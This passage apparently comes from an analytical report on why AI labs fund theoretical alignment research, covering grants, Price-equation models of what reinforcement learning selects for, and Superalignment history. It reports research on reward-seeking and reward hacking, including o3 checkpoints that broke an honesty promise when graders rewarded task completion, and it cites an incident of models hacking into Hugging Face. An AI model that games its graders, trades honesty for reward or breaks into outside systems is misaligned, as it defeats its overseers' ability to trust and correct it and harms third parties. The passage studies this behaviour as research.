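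Silverstein and Ganguli's project is mainly experimental, but it tests a method with a theoretical basis. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its errors, much as a ball rolling through a hilly landscape loses energy to friction until it settles in a valley. The valley it will settle in is hard to predict. In Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, the ball keeps its total energy and doesn't stop moving. If it explores the landscape thoroughly, physics gives the share of time it will spend in each region.

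In a textbook version of this idea, which differs in detail from Silverstein's method, the time spent at a point is proportional to

(E − L)^(n/2 − 1),

where E is the total energy, L is the loss at that point and n is the number of adjustable parameters. Take a network with 100 parameters and an energy of 1. It would spend about 320 times as long in a valley with a loss of 0.1 as in a valley of the same size with a loss of 0.2. Between two valleys with the same loss, it would divide its time according to their size.

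This matters for alignment because a well-behaved network and a badly behaved one may do equally well in training. If researchers knew how likely training was to produce each, they could try to change those odds. UK AISI says the team will examine whether training can be steered towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The formula does not show which solutions are aligned, so someone would still have to work that out.

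### The 2023 Fast Grants

OpenAI had funded outside alignment research before. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme in 2023 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for research costs. OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline.

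The 2023 total was larger than the 2026 grant, but OpenAI did not say how much of it came from Schmidt. The 2026 money went to a fund with its own priorities, whereas in 2023 OpenAI set the priorities itself and chose topics closer to its own research. These included interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty and *weak-to-strong generalisation* (how a strong model behaves after training under a weaker supervisor). A theorist could have applied under scalable oversight, but OpenAI did not list theory as a topic, and the announcement came too early to name any recipients.

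Other lab-backed grants have had more practical aims. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave over $5 million to 11 recipients in one round. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluations of AI agents and synthetic content.

### A bet on theory or a small sum

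In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questioned how seriously the fund's backers took it, calling £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development. OpenAI was then close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion, about 113,000 times its $7.5 million grant. That ratio exaggerates how small the grant was, because a company's valuation is not its budget. Salaries are a more useful comparison. At the base pay Anthropic advertises for its alignment role, the grant would employ about 23 people for a year.

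OpenAI's grant was large for the field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. OpenAI's single grant was more than half of that. It was also much larger than OpenAI's funding for policy work in August 2026. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the company divided $1 million among 14 policy projects that month.

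OpenAI's explanation suggests that the grant left its internal priorities unchanged. The company said outside research would complement its work, and it continued to put much of its alignment effort into scalable methods. Resolution argues that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that people who join a lab to try something else find it hard to resist more urgent work. Resolution competes with the labs for researchers, so it has reason to stress the labs' limits, but its description fits what OpenAI said about its priorities.

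The grant seems to have been a real but inexpensive bet on outside research, including theory. It probably allowed about a dozen more projects to go ahead. If half of the money went to theory, OpenAI spent less than $4 million on it. The company did not commit staff to developing the results.

It is also unclear whether the fund will continue. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI later said, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the fund had left to start Resolution, which may have made another round harder to organise.

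Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) soon awarded Resolution a grant about 21 times the size of OpenAI's. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The money will support both theory and experiments, with a small part set aside for researchers outside Resolution.

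## A mathematical account of what reinforcement learning selects for

Labs have also supported theory with staff time alone. One example is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Apollo Research published on 3 December 2026. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for describing why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible.

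Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative. One researcher thinks training will make models care about their graders, another thinks it will only teach them useful habits, and neither can easily prove the other wrong. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors hope that measuring the selection pressures will give both sides something to test. They checked TSD on different models and training pipelines.

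### How a trait spreads

A trait can be anything researchers can score in a model's responses, such as whether a response mentions the grader. The standard way to break down a change in a trait comes from evolutionary biology and can be derived in a few lines.

Take a single prompt and give each possible response a score s, which is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's rate is the average score, E[s]. A training update makes some responses more likely and others less likely. Let w be the factor by which it multiplies a response's probability, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new rate is then E[w × s] / E[w], and subtracting the old rate gives

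change in rate = E[w × s] / E[w] − E[s] = Cov(w, s) / E[w].

The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive when responses with the trait gain more than the average response. Biologists call this the *selection* term.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a coding problem mention the grader. Of these, 80% pass the tests, compared with 50% of the other answers. An update multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1.2, leaves failing answers unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The average multiplier w is 1.16 for answers that mention the grader and 1.106 for all answers, so the share that mention the grader rises to 0.1 × 1.16 / 1.106, or 10.5%. If the pass rates stayed the same, more than half of the answers would mention the grader after 42 updates.

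By this calculation, reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't help the model pass tests. For example, the model might mention graders mostly in its longer, more careful answers, which pass because they are careful. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless gene can spread because it sits near a useful one.

There is a second term if the score of the same response can change during training. This can't happen with a fixed rule such as "contains the word *grader*", but it can if the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, because a retrained network may process the same text differently. If the update changes a response's score by Δs, the full formula is

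change in average score = Cov(w, s) / E[w] + E[w × Δs] / E[w].

This is the Price equation, and its second part is the *transmission* term.

### Tests on training runs

A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026), applies the Price equation to language models. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As traits, they used features of the model found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into simpler parts.

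They set up the training so that the model's internal response to any given text could not change at the layer they were studying. This removed the transmission term, so any change in a feature's average level had to come from selection. The equation accurately accounted for the changes over 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether its average level rose or fell, but features differed in how far they moved and by what path.

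The accuracy is unsurprising because the Price equation follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it has to hold if researchers measure w and s correctly. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes the equation as an accounting correspondence, not a law of change. The link between early correlation and later direction is more informative because it could have been false. The experiment didn't require anyone to know what the features meant, so it is weak evidence about traits such as honesty.

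To forecast a whole run, researchers need a further claim about how rewards determine w. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one for GRPO, in which each sampled answer pushes the model towards similar answers in proportion to how far its reward is above the group's average. How quickly a behaviour spreads therefore depends on how often the model already shows it and how much better it scores than the alternatives. The Beam team fitted a single learning constant to one run and predicted reward gains on parts of the training aimed at different principles. Predictions based on both a behaviour's frequency and its scoring advantage were better than those based only on how common it was before reinforcement learning began.

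The same reasoning explains why training slows down. In Beam's equation, average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group of answers, so once the answers all score about the same, selection barely raises the average.

### Training runs instead of ideal agents

DeepMind's theorems on incentives and tampering mostly describe what an optimal agent would do or could gain. One objection is that training may never produce an agent that pursues reward. An account based on selection doesn't need to assume that a model has goals, makes plans or acts optimally. Researchers can sample answers from a real model, score them, run an update and see which answers became more likely. If a forecast based on those measurements fails, they can find out which quantity they got wrong.

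This sacrifices generality. DeepMind's control criterion can rule out an incentive in every model that fits a given diagram, whereas the Price equation describes one update in one run and covers only the traits that someone has thought to score. If a model learned to deceive its developers in a way that their detector missed, the equation would still add up exactly, but the deception would not appear in it.

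### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward-seeking is the trait that most concerns Apollo's researchers. Alex Meinke, who co-wrote the TSD paper, complained three days after it came out that people keep confusing reward-seeking with reward hacking. A model hacks its reward if it scores highly by doing something its designers did not intend, whether or not it reasons about its score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

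| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A model rigs the tests because it concludes that this will score higher | A model decides against rigging the tests because a grader would probably notice |
| No reward-seeking | A boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points | A model solves the problem without thinking about its score |

The top-right case is the hardest to detect, because the model does exactly what its developers want as long as it expects a competent grader to check. Developers can't easily train the trait away, since a model that predicts its grader correctly gets the highest score.

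### Why variety could matter

Training might favour reward-seeking under some conditions, even if it doesn't have to produce it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post on which van der Weij gave feedback, uses a toy model to investigate what those conditions are.

The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two types. With probability p, the model thinks about what the grader wants, and its expected reward is a. Otherwise it relies on skills it has learned for that kind of task, and its expected reward is b. Its overall expected reward is therefore

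p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Training raises p if a is larger than b. It also improves both a and b, and each improves faster the more often the model uses the corresponding approach. What the model learns in one training environment may carry over to others.

Training in a single environment can select for reward-seeking if it starts with an advantage and ordinary skill improves slowly, or if the two start equal and reward-seeking improves much faster. With several environments, the outcome depends on which approach transfers better between them. Predicting what the grader will check could help with coding, essays and customer service, while a trick for formatting database queries probably helps only with databases.

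### One environment and ten

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how large the effect can be. Reward-seeking attempts always earn a reward of 0.9. Ordinary attempts earn 0.5 at first and improve steadily to 0.9 over 100 rounds of training, after which reward-seeking has no advantage. At the start, the model seeks reward in 1% of attempts.

A round consists of one update in every environment. Each update raises the log-odds of reward-seeking, log(p / (1 − p)), by

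p × (1 − p) × (a − b),

which is the slope of expected reward with respect to those log-odds. The factor p is there because training can reinforce only what the model tries, and it rarely tries reward-seeking at first. Assume that the habit of reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments, while ordinary skill doesn't transfer at all.

With one environment, the first update adds only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.004, to the log-odds. The advantage shrinks to nothing before reward seeking becomes common, and the model ends up doing it in 1.2% of attempts.

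With ten environments, each round contains ten such updates, and they all strengthen the same habit. Ordinary skill still has to improve separately in each environment, so it takes just as many rounds to catch up. Reward-seeking passes 50% about a third of the way through training, when it still has most of its advantage, and finishes at 99%.

The extra training doesn't explain the difference. Training in ten environments for 100 rounds takes 1,000 updates, but 1,000 updates in the single environment would still leave reward-seeking at 1.2%, because its advantage would be gone after the first 100. *Physics of RL* likewise hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

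Everything depends on the assumption about transfer, as the final rate of reward-seeking shows:

| Environments | Only reward-seeking transfers | Ordinary skill transfers equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1.2% |

In the last column, ten environments strengthen reward-seeking ten times as fast, but ordinary skill also catches up ten times as fast, so variety makes no difference.

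The result also depends on how often the model seeks reward at the start. If it did so in 10% of attempts instead of 1%, a single environment would raise the rate to about 80%. If it began at 0.1%, reward-seeking would need about 50 environments to dominate, compared with six from a start of 1%. *Physics of RL* reports a scaling law of this kind, in which a log-log plot of the number of environments required against the starting rate is close to a straight line. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics. These dynamics suggest that developers should examine a model closely before reinforcement learning starts.

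The post also reports simulations in which the environments differed from one another. Reward-seeking still grew with variety as long as it helped on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skills, a slightly weaker condition than in the worked example.

*Physics of RL* states its assumptions openly, several of which are probably false. Real attempts don't fall neatly into two types, and a model that gets better at coding presumably also gets better at coding to please a grader. One commenter wanted the model to include the cost of learning a skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. This is probably the most important objection, because it means that variety favours anything that transfers, including a general habit of working out what the user wants. The toy model doesn't predict which general habit training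 will select. That depends on how well each one scores and transfers, which researchers would have to measure.

The post suggests testing the equations with small models built for the purpose. Researchers could choose tasks on which reward-seeking helps, fine-tune the models to seek reward more often at the start, and then train them on one environment or many. According to the post, analyzing existing training runs would be hopeless because nobody could isolate any one assumption.

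### Opposed beliefs in o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) details the experiment by Apollo and OpenAI from the first section. The paper treats reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so the experiment changes that belief and tests whether the behaviour changes too.

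The researchers use invented documents to give the model the belief, because a capable model might not believe a preference stated in the prompt, or might recognise that it is being tested. The documents describe only what various parties want and never show an AI system acting on those wishes, so the model can't copy an example.

An early version of the method taught the model about one party at a time, and it failed. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs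 that use comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader prefers them, users don't) − R(users prefer them, grader doesn't).

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens of documents, split equally between the two parties.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

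They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. Across 14 coding evaluations and three aspects of coding style, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the results changed comparatively little during the run. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to any stated preference.

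Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but it can finish the task only by breaking that promise. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if graders reward finishing | Breaks its promise if graders reward honesty | Difference |
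|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any documents, so learning that graders reward task completion did not make it noticeably less honest. The large change came when it learned that graders reward honesty and began keeping its word. This is still a bad sign, since it suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it believed graders reward.

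Reading the model's reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this test because two o3 checkpoints would have looked almost the same. Both reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking.

These checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Another of their results suggests that the trait could arise from training that teaches a model to cheat. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

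The o3 results fit the toy model but don't test its main prediction. The later checkpoints had more training of every kind, and nobody varied the number of environments while holding the amount of training fixed. The measurement also can't be used directly in the selection term, which requires a score for each response, because sensitivity to a belief can be seen only by comparing many responses from two copies of a model.

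### No effect in Olmo 3

vigji, who found no such effect in Olmo 3, ran the replication during ARENA 9.0, a training course, and published it on 4 December 2026. Olmo 3 suited the purpose because its developers have released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.

The difference may have arisen because Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to favour reward-seeking, which would be consistent with the toy model, or because Olmo is too weak to reason usefully about graders. The documents may also have failed to change its behaviour for unrelated reasons. Højmark and colleagues found that even their own models often failed to recall the planted beliefs in some environments. Anyone can investigate these explanations, because vigji released the code, the documents and all the outputs.

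Two days later, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cited an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that they must have generalised from pursuing high scores, since training would surely not have rewarded the hack itself. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that every model trained this way becomes reward-seeking, though frontier models go through far more reinforcement learning.

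### What OpenAI and Anthropic contributed

The visible lab support for TSD is the time of two employees, Gabriel Wu of OpenAI and Richard Qi of Anthropic. Apollo Research attributes the paper's research agenda and broader judgments about AI risk to Apollo's authors alone. Wu's and Qi's involvement is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic paid for the project, asked for it or agrees with its conclusions.

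OpenAI contributed more to the July measurement. Its employees worked on the study with Apollo, the team had access to unreleased checkpoints of o3, and OpenAI described the work on its alignment blog. For this kind of theory, such access may be more useful than a grant. Outsiders can derive the equations, but to test them on a frontier model they need versions saved partway through its training, which only the developer has.

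## Why these projects won support

It is usually possible to find out who paid for this research, but rarely why. A lab might support theory for at least six reasons:

- someone senior values it;
- it needs few staff and little computing power;
- it could lead to a training method the lab would use;
- it produces publications and attracts recruits;
- an outside partner shares the work;
- it improves the lab's reputation.

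Most of the evidence on these explanations is circumstantial, but several team leaders have described what they wanted from research, and others have explained why they left.

### Senior sponsors

The clearest case of a senior sponsor is Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who co-authored several papers on incentives and reward tampering. His own academic field was the theory of idealised agents. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter, and the two of them proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence. It scores a policy π by adding up

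2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the policy can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

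With this background, Legg probably needed little persuading that theorems about ideal agents were worth funding. Hutter later supervised Tom Everitt's doctorate, so some of DeepMind's early safety theory came from Legg's academic circle. But Legg did not co-write the 2016 paper on interruption, the 2023 debate protocols or the proofs about world models.

Legg's later roles reveal less about support for theory in particular. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, call him the "executive sponsor" of the whole safety team, most of whose work was experimental. By April 2025 he also led the company's AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025). His support helps explain why the team existed, but not why it sometimes chose theoretical work over experiments.

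At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-wrote the debate paper while leading safety research. Scott Aaronson wrote in 2024 that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, also senior figures at OpenAI, were the two central people who recruited him and then served as his "bosses". Leike also had a theoretical background, as another of Hutter's doctoral students.

### What Leike wanted from theory

Leike described his plans in July 2023, in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI had just announced the Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. The team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. It had about 20 people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Leike wanted to hire machine learning researchers and engineers, including people new to alignment, and to find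 ways to "turn compute into alignment".

When Filan asked what other groups could usefully do, Leike saw "a lot more scope for theory work than people are currently doing", particularly on scalable oversight and perhaps on how models generalise. He thought little of the existing theory was aimed at the experimental methods his team favoured. Theorists also tended to find that a problem was too hard to say anything meaningful about, or that their result needed assumptions that don't hold in practice.

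One of the labs' more sympathetic managers hoped that aligning superintelligence would eventually involve formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. But he didn't expect even the first automated researchers to start on this, because they would first have to align their own successors. Those successors could then try very different kinds of research. He therefore saw theory mainly as work for outsiders to do now and for AI systems to do later.

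Filan also asked about Sutskever's requests that Aaronson define goodness in the language of complexity theory. Leike turned this into a question for experiments. He said language models have already been trained on a lot of text about how people think about morality, so the problem is to extract that knowledge and perhaps use it as a reward signal.

The team's modest first goal also made it less worried about theoretical limits. In the discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, someone replying on the team's behalf was surprised that obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds about debate, and said there had never been good reason to believe that such methods would scale indefinitely. The team hoped to use them mainly on automated researchers of roughly human ability.

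### Low cost

A proof needs much less computing power than an experiment on a large model, which can be an advantage inside a lab. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that company leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips. Aaronson could design his watermark without extra chips, although an engineer later had to build and test it.

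Nearly all of these projects were inexpensive, but if low cost were decisive, the labs would support more theory and publish many more theorems. A theorist also takes up a position that could go to someone else. Google DeepMind's two main safety teams had an estimated 30 to 50 people in 2024, according to a reply under the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, so a single theorist would have been 2% or 3% of the staff.

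The exceptions are OpenAI's human trials of debate and Google DeepMind's debate training experiment. Both labs were evidently willing to spend more on debate than purely theoretical work would cost.

### A possible use in training

Leike told Filan that commercial value had made alignment research more attractive to labs. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward. It made language models much more useful to customers, so companies had a reason to invest in research that might produce similar methods. If he was right, theoretical research should win support more easily when it could change how a lab trains its models.

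These projects all relate to how labs train models. Debate is the clearest example, because its inventors proposed it as a training method from the start. The reward tampering work led to two training methods, decoupled approval and MONA, and the 2026 framework on what reinforcement learning selects for describes training that labs already do.

Google DeepMind funded theory partly to help decide which experiments to run. In 2024, its safety leads, Shah and colleagues, said they hoped for a debate protocol that would not require the honest debater to write out the whole argument, and expected any success to influence which protocols the team tested.

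The same update explains why the team decided to stop investing in the "science of deep learning". Some of its members had studied *grokking*, in which a network suddenly does much better on new examples long after it has almost mastered its training data. Their explanation correctly predicted several new phenomena. But Shah and colleagues had hoped that understanding how training works would make models safer, and this had mostly not happened. Other work was more promising, though they were keen for others to pursue this research.

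By 2026 the team's work had moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence. It had avoided working on Gemini's immediate problems because this took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. The leads now believed that current models resembled the systems that would soon speed up AI research, and that near-future Gemini models might drive that research themselves. They wanted results the company could use in production.

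Theory remained a small part of the work under these priorities. Most of the effort on supervising stronger systems went into debate experiments, alongside the work on prover-estimator debate. The team had also formalised *opaque serial depth*, a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Developers can use it to judge whether a new type of model's written reasoning will still reveal what the model is doing.

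Support for causal theory is harder to explain by its use in training. Shah and colleagues said in 2024 that it informed methods for managing an agent's incentives, and MONA is one such method. But Shah and Farquhar say its main aim is to find out how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They hope to develop it into a general theory of how to interpret behaviour. The team has kept this work going while moving most of its effort towards production.

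### Publications and recruits

Nearly every case produced papers, so publication cannot explain why some projects won support and others didn't. Aaronson's watermark is an exception, since OpenAI supported it for two years and he never published a paper on it. Publication may still have helped other projects. Shah and colleagues mentioned that the 2024 proof about causal world models had received an honourable mention for best paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

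There is little sign that the labs used theory to recruit. Leike was looking for people with machine learning experience, and the labs' job advertisements mostly list engineering skills. A theorem about debate could attract complexity theorists, but the labs were trying to hire few of them. In Aaronson's case, universities may benefit more. As his time at OpenAI ended, he planned to recruit students in Texas to work on theoretical computer science and AI safety.

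### Outside partners

Six of the nine cases involved substantial help from universities, the UK AI Security Institute or Apollo Research.

An outside partner reduces the lab's costs and can keep a subject going when few employees work on it. Shah and colleagues said that much of the work on causal incentives was done with outside collaborators. However, the team also advises many outside projects that are not theoretical, so having a partner doesn't distinguish theory from the rest of its research. Shah and Farquhar counted over 70 pieces of outside work in two years.

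In Christiano's *AMA*, an online question session in 2021, a researcher on causal incentives conceded that the group had not engaged much with safety problems over the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit within people's PhDs. University partners were paying for much of the labour, and their requirements helped determine which theorems the group worked on first.

### Reputation

Reputation is the hardest motive to test, because a lab motivated by it would probably give other reasons. It is most plausible for OpenAI's grant to the UK fund, which the company and the government publicised, and for Aaronson's appointment, where some of his readers suspected it.

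Reputation is a much less plausible motive for DeepMind's support of theory. "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) attracted news coverage mainly because reporters misunderstood it. Few people outside the field would think better of a company for proving that Q-learning is safely interruptible. DeepMind also supported the work on causal incentives for years, even though it got less attention still.

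### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that don't fit or lack evidence | Stated as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior sponsor | Causal incentives, reward tampering, debate at OpenAI, theoretical computer scientists | Interruption, world models, efficient debate, grants, what reinforcement learning selects for | Partly: Aaronson names his recruiters |
| Low cost | All of the proofs, and the grants | Human trials of debate at OpenAI, debate training at Google DeepMind | No |
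| Use in training | Reward tampering, both debate cases, what reinforcement learning selects for; causal incentives in part | Interruption, world models, watermarking, grants | Yes, by Google DeepMind's safety leads for debate theory |
| Publications and recruits | Most cases produced papers | Watermarking; little evidence of recruiting in any case | No |
| Outside partner | Causal incentives, reward tampering, interruption, efficient debate, grants, what reinforcement learning selects for | Debate at OpenAI, the main proofs about world models; theoretical computer scientists only in part | Yes, by OpenAI for its grant |
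| Reputation | Possibly the grants and Aaronson's post | Most of DeepMind's theory | No, only suspected by outsiders |

Low cost and outside partners are the reasons that fit the most cases, but they are also the least informative because they apply to much research that isn't theory. A possible use in training fits fewer cases but has better direct evidence. This reason has probably become more important since 2024, at least at Google DeepMind.

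All nine projects in the comparison won support, which is a serious weakness. The labs don't publish the proposals they reject, so readers can't check whether other theorists were turned down despite having a senior sponsor, an outside partner and a link to training. The grokking work is a partial exception, but the team ended it after the research had succeeded. Nine cases are also very few for testing six explanations, which can combine in 64 ways if each either applies or doesn't. The reward tampering work fits four of the explanations, and nothing in its history helps distinguish between them.

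Most of the direct evidence comes from people explaining their own decisions. Team leaders writing public summaries have reason to make past choices look deliberate, and researchers tend to attribute a project's support to its merits.

Some projects may exist mainly because a researcher already on staff wanted to do them. At Google DeepMind, for example, researchers mostly choose their own topics. The history of research on debate is also consistent with this explanation, since OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK institute each supported new work on it while Geoffrey Irving was there.

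### Christiano's departure

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In April 2021 he announced that he was working full-time on his new Alignment Research Center. Answering questions a few days later, he said he had left OpenAI largely to do "more conceptual/theoretical" work. He said there were various reasons OpenAI wasn't the best place for it, but didn't list them.

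He also gave more ordinary reasons. Many of the colleagues he talked to had left, which made staying less useful, and the resulting reorganisation seemed a good time to change his team's management. He would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him in charge of the team.

Christiano had spent years at OpenAI because he wanted a strong team applying the best available methods to the most capable models, and he still recommended that kind of work there. Such a team could prevent failures caused by carelessness and would be needed to adopt any big new ideas. He did not say that OpenAI had refused to fund theory. Running the team probably left him little time for it, which would be a problem of management as much as money.

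His own research was also risky. He thought he had about an even chance of finding an algorithm that looked, on paper, as though it should align powerful systems. He said the people around him were doubtful but happy for him to try. A nonprofit built around that question could accept that risk more easily than a company team with models to train.

Theorists also disagreed about which theory was worth doing. Christiano thought causal incentive analysis could help reinforcement learning researchers reason more carefully. But he expected most systems that companies wanted to deploy to have some problematic control incentives, so developers couldn't simply reject every system that had them. He was somewhat more excited about work on the theory of learning. DeepMind kept supporting the causal work, so a project evidently didn't need the approval of leading theorists elsewhere.

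Christiano's return to OpenAI in 2026, as a member of its nonprofit board, was not a return to paid theory.

### The break-up of Superalignment

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals (Daily Maverick, 2024).

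Leike gave a different account, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His resignation thread, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, lists subjects he thought deserved more effort. They include security, monitoring, robustness and societal impact, but not theory.

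The dispute was partly about computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One said OpenAI never explained whether the promise meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Five said the shortage became worse after Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had been the team's only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. These sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

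This supports the view that a senior sponsor matters, but the team that lost its sponsor was mainly experimental. A chip shortage probably affected theorists less. Aaronson planned to spend the last months of his leave trying to get his watermark deployed.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by calling for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. They added that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean that they put much more emphasis on testing current models than on developing theoretical approaches for future ones. That is a fair reading of their priorities, but they did not say they were cutting theory.

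Aaronson similarly concluded from the fight over Altman's job that AI companies would slow down only in response to dramatic evidence of danger, and that tests for dangerous capabilities had therefore become more important relative to other safety research. But when a reader worried that purely empirical safety work would always lag behind the models, he agreed, and said this was why better theory was urgently needed.

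The safety staff continued to shrink after the break-up. In August 2024, Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI's leaders may have preferred experiments, but theoretical work continued after Sutskever and Leike left. Adam Kalai, an OpenAI employee, and his co-authors published their theorems on hallucination and consensus sampling in 2025, and in 2026 the company paid for outside theoretical work through its grant to the UK fund.

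### Why Anthropic has few cases

Anthropic appears in only two of the nine cases, the UK fund and the Apollo-led paper on reinforcement learning. People outside the company led the theoretical work in both.

Anthropic's researchers have done conceptual work that comes close to theory-heavy alignment research. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), whose lead author, Evan Hubinger, had recently joined Anthropic from MIRI, considers how to use a very capable text predictor safely. A user might ask it to predict what a successful alignment researcher would write several years from now. One danger is that the predictor might expect an AI system, possibly a misaligned one, to have written most such documents by then, and imitate that system. The paper examines this and other risks in detail, but its main results are arguments and strategies, with no central theorem or formal protocol.

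Anthropic's published priorities also lean towards experiments. In January 2025 its alignment researchers recommended technical directions to others in the field, including evaluations, monitoring, AI control, scalable oversight and robustness to attack. Some of these could involve mathematics, but most of the list is things to measure, detect or train.

Anthropic may have funded less of this research partly because it was founded in 2021, after OpenAI's work on debate and much of DeepMind's early theory. Its chief executive, Amodei, co-wrote the debate paper, so his views are a better explanation than unfamiliarity. Irving recalls that Amodei, while at OpenAI, believed good behaviour would carry over to more capable models. That belief gives more reason to study current models and less reason to pay for proofs about future ones.

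Leike, who had publicly called for more theory, joined Anthropic as a research leader later in May 2024. His arrival has not obviously changed the company's record, but there was little reason to expect that it would. He had told Filan in 2023 that he recommended theory mainly as work for other groups, and both of Anthropic's cases follow that pattern.
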